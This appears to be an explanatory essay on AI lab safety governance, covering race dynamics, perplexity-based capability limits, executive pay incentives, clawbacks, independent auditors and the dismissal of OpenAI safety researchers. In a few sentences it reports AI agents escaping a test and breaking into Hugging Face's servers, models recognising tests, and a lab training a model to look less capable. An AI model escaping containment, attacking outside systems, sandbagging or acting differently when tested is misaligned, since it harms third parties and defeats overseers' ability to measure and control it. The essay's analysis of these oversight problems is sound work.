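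Competition can also improve safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own strategy, but it is consistent with eleven companies publishing safety frameworks after Anthropic did. However, labs may be more willing to copy a document or a testing method than a long delay. OpenAI's April 2025 framework let it relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

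Amodei also thinks the leading lab has more power to raise the other labs' standards, which gives even a careful lab a reason to race. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's stock market filing as saying that the company would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to build better AI. A month later, Amodei asked lawmakers to limit that process by making labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. The difference between 14 days and 60 roughly indicates how much restraint the company thinks it can exercise without its competitors.

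### A limit for every lab

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

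A shared limit would remove the advantage of launching first, provided every lab measured ability in the same way. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word. If it gave the words that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

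perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/n).

A model that gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of √16, or 4, as if it had chosen each time among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. The measure has advantages for an agreement between rivals because a computer can calculate it in the same way for every model, and nobody has to judge whether an answer is good.

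On December 4 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published his company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea. But in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

Suppose the labs agree that no model may go below a perplexity of 4 on a chosen set of texts without extra safeguards. A lab could stop training its model to predict text once it reached 4.1 and use the rest of its computing power for reinforcement learning. The model might get much better at writing software or breaking into computers without predicting ordinary text any better, and it would still be within the limit. Holmström and Milgrom's economic model predicts the same shift when an employer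 restricts one task but not a substitute for it. A lab could also train a model to predict the chosen texts slightly worse so that it looks less capable, whereas companies usually game measures to look more capable.

Kaplan's employer competes with OpenAI and might prefer a different metric, but the objection does not depend on who makes it. Labs could combine perplexity with tests of what models can do and limits on computing power for all kinds of training. Each addition would make evasion harder but would also give the labs more to disagree about.

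American competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree to delay their products can look like a cartel. The Associated Press reported that in September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. A law requiring the delay could solve this problem, and would also cover American labs that refused to join.

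It would not bind labs in China. Lifland (2026) welcomed Amodei's essay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier", Part 2*, but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. They disagree about how long the safety work will take, and a lab's test results cannot yet settle that.

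## Making a reward for safety harder to game

Until a law or an agreement sets the same limits for every lab, each lab's limits depend on its own staff, most of whom earn more when the lab releases a model. A safety bonus alone is unlikely to outweigh that gain for a senior executive.

An executive at the invented lab holds $20 million in shares and can earn a bonus of up to $2 million, a fifth of it for safety. In September she can release a model before the evaluators have finished testing it. If the release raises the lab's valuation by 10%, her shares gain $2 million. A safety score of zero costs her at most $400,000, so she ends up at least $1.6 million better off even if the directors are certain to find out.

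The lab could instead cancel some of her pay whenever it found that she had broken its release rules. The economist Gary Becker analysed crime in 1968 by comparing the gain from an offence with the penalty and the chance of receiving it. If the lab detects half of all breaches, the average penalty per breach exceeds her $2 million gain only if she forfeits more than $4 million each time she is caught. That is twice her whole bonus, so the lab would have to take some of her shares as well.

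Directors may also detect a breach and excuse it. The condition then becomes

forfeiture > gain / (chance of detection × chance that directors enforce the penalty).

| Chance of detection | Chance of enforcement | Forfeiture must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | $2.5 million |
| 50% | 100% | $4 million |
| 50% | 50% | $8 million |
| 10% | 100% | $20 million |
| 10% | 50% | $40 million |

The last figure is more than she owns. A smaller penalty might be enough if she worried about her reputation or disliked gambling with her savings. But if she controls the evaluators' budget, she can cut it until they detect only a quarter of breaches, and a $4 million forfeiture then costs her $1 million less on average. A large penalty therefore gives her a reason to weaken the evaluators, unless the lab puts them outside her control.

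### Scorers who don't work for the person they score

The best evidence for independent scoring comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which researchers instead assigned auditors at random to some of these factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

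Auditors chosen by the factories often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real emissions were higher. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit. The factories then reduced their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment can't show which change mattered most. Emissions readings are also easier to check than judgments about an assistant, because a second engineer can measure the same chimney, while two evaluators may disagree about whether an assistant endorsed a delusion.

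The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for companies that build the most advanced AI models, applies a similar principle to executives. The company's management of severe risks, including its risk assessments, should be supported and monitored by one executive, who must not also run research or product development. The company should also give the people responsible for these risks enough staff, money, information and computing power.

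This separation protects an evaluator from the product manager but not from the chief executive, who may manage both. When directors score the chief executive, none of her employees can give them a fully independent opinion. Outside reviewers like the teams that inspect nuclear plants can, but they depend on the company to show them its problems. Independent scorers may also be too cautious, because a six-week delay doesn't hurt them. A lab could look for this by checking later whether the problems they raised were real.

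### Cash instead of shares

An evaluator who reports to the right person may still own shares that lose value if she delays a model. Other professions try to avoid this conflict. American rules forbid accountants from owning shares in the companies they audit. In 2009 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, adopted principles under which banks should pay their risk-control staff independently of the business areas they oversee.

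An AI lab could pay its evaluators entirely in cash. If the invented lab has 50 evaluators and gives each of them $600,000 in shares a year, replacing the shares with cash would cost $30 million a year, which a company worth $300 billion can afford. Evaluators who already own shares could sell them and invest the money elsewhere.

The main objection is that colleagues may take an evaluator more seriously if she owns shares, because they can see that recommending a delay costs her money. Owning shares also makes her one of the staff, and people may accept bad news more readily from a colleague than from someone they see as an outsider.

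That matters if the launch depends on persuading people, but a release gate should depend on the test result, no matter who reports it. Paying evaluators in cash therefore seems better, since owning shares can sway even an honest evaluator's close calls. This argument rests mostly on the comparison with auditors, because no lab has published a test of whether evaluators paid in cash judge differently.

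Evaluators paid in cash would still have a stake in the lab's success, since they could lose their jobs if it failed. If the shares rose tenfold and their colleagues became rich, some of the best evaluators might move to product teams. The lab would also have to decide who counts as an evaluator. The chief executive often makes the final judgment about risk but is the person least likely to give up her shares.

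### Paying for bad news

Evaluators see only part of what happens inside a lab, so the lab also needs other employees to report problems. *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022) draws on interviews with eight people whose work involved the risks of AI systems. One of them had worked at a company that gave employees a bonus if a failure they had warned about later happened. The interviews also suggested that some organisations avoid looking for hazards because they fear being blamed for what they find.

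The bonus that the interviewee described pays engineers for reporting a weakness only if it later causes harm, which gives them a reason not to help repair it. A lab would do better to pay as soon as someone independent confirms the problem. It should pay more for serious problems, or employees will look for trivial ones, and it should not pay people for finding faults they introduced themselves.

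Large rewards seem to encourage people to expose fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines frauds at large American companies. People who expose fraud against the US government can receive a share of the money it recovers, which matters most in health care because the government pays for so much of it. Employees exposed 41% of the health care frauds, compared with 14% of those in other industries. The gap is large, although health care may differ in other ways that contribute to it.

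A small bonus may not be enough. In the same study, 82% of the employees who had exposed a fraud and whose names were known said they were fired, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. An AI researcher who reported her own lab could also lose unvested shares worth far more than any internal reward. Protection from punishment, which aviation offers to pilots who report honest mistakes, may therefore matter more than money.

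### Wells Fargo's paired measures and announced inspections

Companies can also make gaming easier to notice by measuring two things at once. Andrew Grove, who ran the chip company Intel, recommended this in his 1983 book *High Output Management*. A manager judged on keeping stocks of parts low may let them run out, so Grove advised tracking shortages too.

A lab could compare the number of near misses its staff report with the number of flaws outsiders find. If staff reports fall from 40 to 20 in a year, the lab may have become safer. But if outsiders' findings rise from 10 to 20 in the same year, and outsiders searched no harder, staff have probably stopped reporting some near misses.

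Wells Fargo, a large American bank, shows how employees can game a pair of measures. Managers pressed branch staff to sell each customer as many products as possible, and staff responded by opening accounts without permission. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties. It had dismissed about 5,300 employees over five years, and it later estimated that up to 3.5 million accounts might have been unauthorised.

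The bank also tracked how many new accounts customers put money into, which should have exposed fake accounts because they would normally stay empty. Some employees moved customers' money into the fake accounts to make them look real. Even so, the share of accounts with money in them fell for several years, according to a 2017 report by the bank's independent directors. The decline was a warning, but managers were reluctant to lower the sales goals.

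Inspections failed when staff knew about them in advance. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2017 that Wells Fargo branches often had at least a day's notice of internal inspections, which gave employees time to hide improper practices. English hospitals had similarly brought in extra staff for the periods when officials were measuring their emergency departments.

Surprise inspections prevent this kind of preparation, but AI labs also have to worry about models that recognise tests. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected the standard laboratory emissions test and turned up the pollution controls for it. Engineers at West Virginia University discovered the high emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. An AI lab could likewise check a random sample of real conversations, with protections for users' privacy, as well as conversations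 that evaluators have written.

The sample has to be large enough that an assistant within the limit rarely fails by chance. Suppose the lab's limit is 1%, and the assistant really endorses delusions in 0.5% of the relevant conversations. It would exceed the limit in about 8% of samples of 200 conversations, but in fewer than 1% of samples of 2,000. Changing the test often makes it harder to compare results from one year to the next. A lab could keep some of the old questions secret and reuse them, though they might eventually leak.

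### Pay that banks hold back

None of these checks makes a breach expensive for the executive who commits it. Banks have tried to do that by deferring bonuses for years, so that directors can cancel them if a problem emerges. Once a bank has paid a bonus, it has to claw the money back, and may have to go to court to do so.

By April 2017, Wells Fargo's board had taken about $69 million from the bank's former chief executive, John Stumpf, and $67 million from Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches. Only about $28 million of this was pay that Stumpf had already received. The other four fifths or so came from shares and options that the bank could simply cancel.

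These penalties would be large enough to deter the executive in the example. But Wells Fargo already had rules for cancelling and recovering pay while the fake accounts were increasing in number. Its executives may have thought they would never face such a penalty, or may not have seen the sales practices as a threat to their own pay.

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators made deferral a standard part of bankers' pay. The FSB's 2009 standards called for banks to defer at least 40% to 60% of senior staff's bonuses, usually for three years or more. From 2015, Britain required banks to be able to claw back bonuses for at least seven years, and from 2016 it made senior managers wait up to seven years for the last of their deferred pay.

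Researchers have found it hard to show that these rules made banks safer, because governments were also making banks hold more capital and submit to closer supervision. Laboratory evidence is somewhat encouraging. For a 2018 Bank of England working paper, Harris, Mercieca and colleagues asked volunteers to choose between investments. They took less risk when they could lose a bonus after a bad result, but the effect weakened when they had to reach a high target to earn any bonus, like the product manager who needs 50 million users by December.

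Executives can also avoid a clawback by changing how they game the numbers. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015) found that American companies manipulated their accounts less after introducing clawbacks for false accounts, but made more use of methods the clawbacks did not cover, such as cutting research spending to raise the year's profit. An AI lab that punished executives only for skipping a test could similarly end up with tests that were complete but too easy.

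Longer deferral does not always make managers more careful. In *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (2022), Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp modeled mathematically how banks would respond to such rules. In the model, moderate deferral could make managers more careful in some conditions, but very strict requirements made them less careful because the bank changed the rest of the pay contract in response. Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner found that banks made a similar adjustment when the European Union capped bonuses in 2014, raising fixed pay to make up for the cap. They found no clear reduction in risk-taking.

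In 2020 Hong Kong's banking regulator was still calling for further work on incentives to prevent misconduct (HKMA, 2020). Britain has since relaxed its rules on bankers' pay. It abolished the bonus cap in October 2023, and in October 2025 its regulators cut the minimum wait for senior managers' deferred bonuses to four years, roughly half the earlier period. Banks can also start paying out the deferred part after one year instead of three. The regulators wanted to help British banks compete for staff while still discouraging reckless risks. An AI lab that held back pay for years would also find it harder to compete for staff if its competitors paid immediately.

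For the executive in the example, the lab could hold back $5 million for four years after each major release. That is more than the $4 million needed to deter her if the lab detects half of all breaches and always enforces the penalty. The lab should hold the money in cash or ordinary bonds, because extra shares would increase her gain from a rushed release. Four years may be long enough to discover that an assistant encouraged delusions, but a rare disaster may take longer to occur.

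### Who declares a breach, and who can excuse it

The repaired plan still depends on someone deciding that the executive broke a rule. If the directors approved the release themselves, declaring a breach means admitting their own mistake. They may also fear that she will resign, or that a public penalty will help people suing the company.

Wells Fargo's board was slow to penalize executives. The Los Angeles Times described the bank's sales pressure and the resulting misconduct in December 2013, but the board did not cancel Stumpf's and Tolstedt's unvested shares until September 2016, a week after senators publicly questioned Stumpf. Transocean's directors cancelled only half of the executives' safety award after the Deepwater Horizon explosion. An AI lab's directors could be just as lenient if a breach caused no visible harm and the new model was selling well.

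A lab could reduce this discretion by tying the first step to an event that directors don't control. Under the European Commission's code, companies must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. They normally have two days after learning that a model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Whenever it filed such a report, the lab could automatically freeze the deferred pay of the executives responsible while an outside panel investigated.

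The freeze should not be a punishment. The code does not treat an incident report as an admission of wrongdoing, and if executives lost money whenever the lab filed one, they would argue that incidents were too minor to report. The panel should cancel pay only if someone broke a rule or hid information, and the penalty should be larger for hiding an incident than for causing it.

Someone would also need the power to make exceptions, because rules written in advance will sometimes produce unfair results. The lab could require the panel's approval for each exception and publish the reasons and the amount the executive kept. Panel members would need fixed terms so that the board could not replace them during a case. As far as public documents show, no leading lab has an arrangement like this.

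The European code is much less demanding. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include incentives and independence for risk staff that "discourage excessive systemic-risk-taking and encourage an unbiased assessment" of risks. "Systemic" risks are the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. The code has no minimum weight for safety, no deferral period and no rule on shares. A company could also cite other examples instead, such as anonymous staff surveys.

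The code's approach resembles the FSB's guidance for bank supervisors on risk culture, which also covers the example leaders set, open challenge and incentives. Bank regulators added percentages and numbers of years to such principles, and European regulators could do the same for AI. The code is voluntary, but companies that don't follow it must show that they comply with the EU's AI Act in another way. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce compliance from August 2, 2026, including by demanding information or recalling a model.

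### Auditors that the labs choose

American labs have agreed to outside checks without a law requiring them. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business signed four commitments at the White House, covering internal controls, outside assessment and review by an independent committee of each board. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it had no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Human Resources Director noted in *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) that the agreement also named no auditors.

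The companies agreed that by the end of 2026 each would engage an outside auditor and set up its own team to oversee the safety of its models. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The commitment on board oversight is softer. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review its compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

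Each company will choose its own auditor. The White House statement does not specify who pays, so the companies presumably will. The same arrangement produced false pollution reports in Gujarat. An auditor that blocks a release could lose the client, and one with only a few large clients can't easily afford that.

The European code defines an independent outsider more strictly, as someone with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. An auditor that earned most of its income from one lab would struggle to meet that definition. The six companies could instead pay into a common fund and let someone else assign their auditors, as the researchers did in Gujarat. They would still have to agree on who assigns the auditors and how to protect each company's secrets from an auditor that also works for its rivals.

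Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules for the profession, but the question is fair. In Gujarat, other engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements. For AI, a second team could rerun a random selection of tests on the same model.

A government body could do this work, but it might also face pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the US government's centre for AI safety, which is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, were asked to report informally to a White House office. A government that wants its country's labs to beat foreign competitors may be almost as reluctant to hear bad news as the labs are.

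### The dismissals at OpenAI

Any auditor depends on employees who are willing to talk. On October 1, 2026, two days after the White House agreement, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

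Korbak had been a contact for METR, an independent evaluator. OpenAI had brought METR in after its own AI agents escaped from a test in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI gave him no more detail, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing documents.

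Wang, by contrast, said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an OpenAI computing error had made accessible to her, and had reported it within minutes. This account comes from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by people who support AI whistleblowers. All three denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

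OpenAI rejected that explanation. It said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It also said its work required a high degree of trust. A lab has good reasons to control such information, since a leak could help a competitor or a hacker. But OpenAI has not explained publicly what each researcher did wrong, so outsiders can't judge which account is right.

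The dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking candidly, whether or not OpenAI acted fairly. The researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about them had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. An employee asked to help the new external auditor may now decide it is safest to answer only the exact question, and the auditor would then learn less.

The European code includes a ban on retaliation among its examples of a healthy risk culture. The ban covers people who give information about severe risks to "competent authorities", which probably means public bodies and not a private evaluator like METR. Labs that hire private auditors could write similar protection into the contract. They could list in advance what employees may share, let the auditor question staff without a manager present, and require an outside reviewer to approve the dismissal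 of anyone who works with the auditor.

Legal protection after a dismissal can come too late. Wells Fargo dismissed a manager in 2010 after he reported suspected fraud by employees he supervised. The US Labor Department ordered the bank to reinstate him and pay him about $5.4 million in April 2017, about seven years later.
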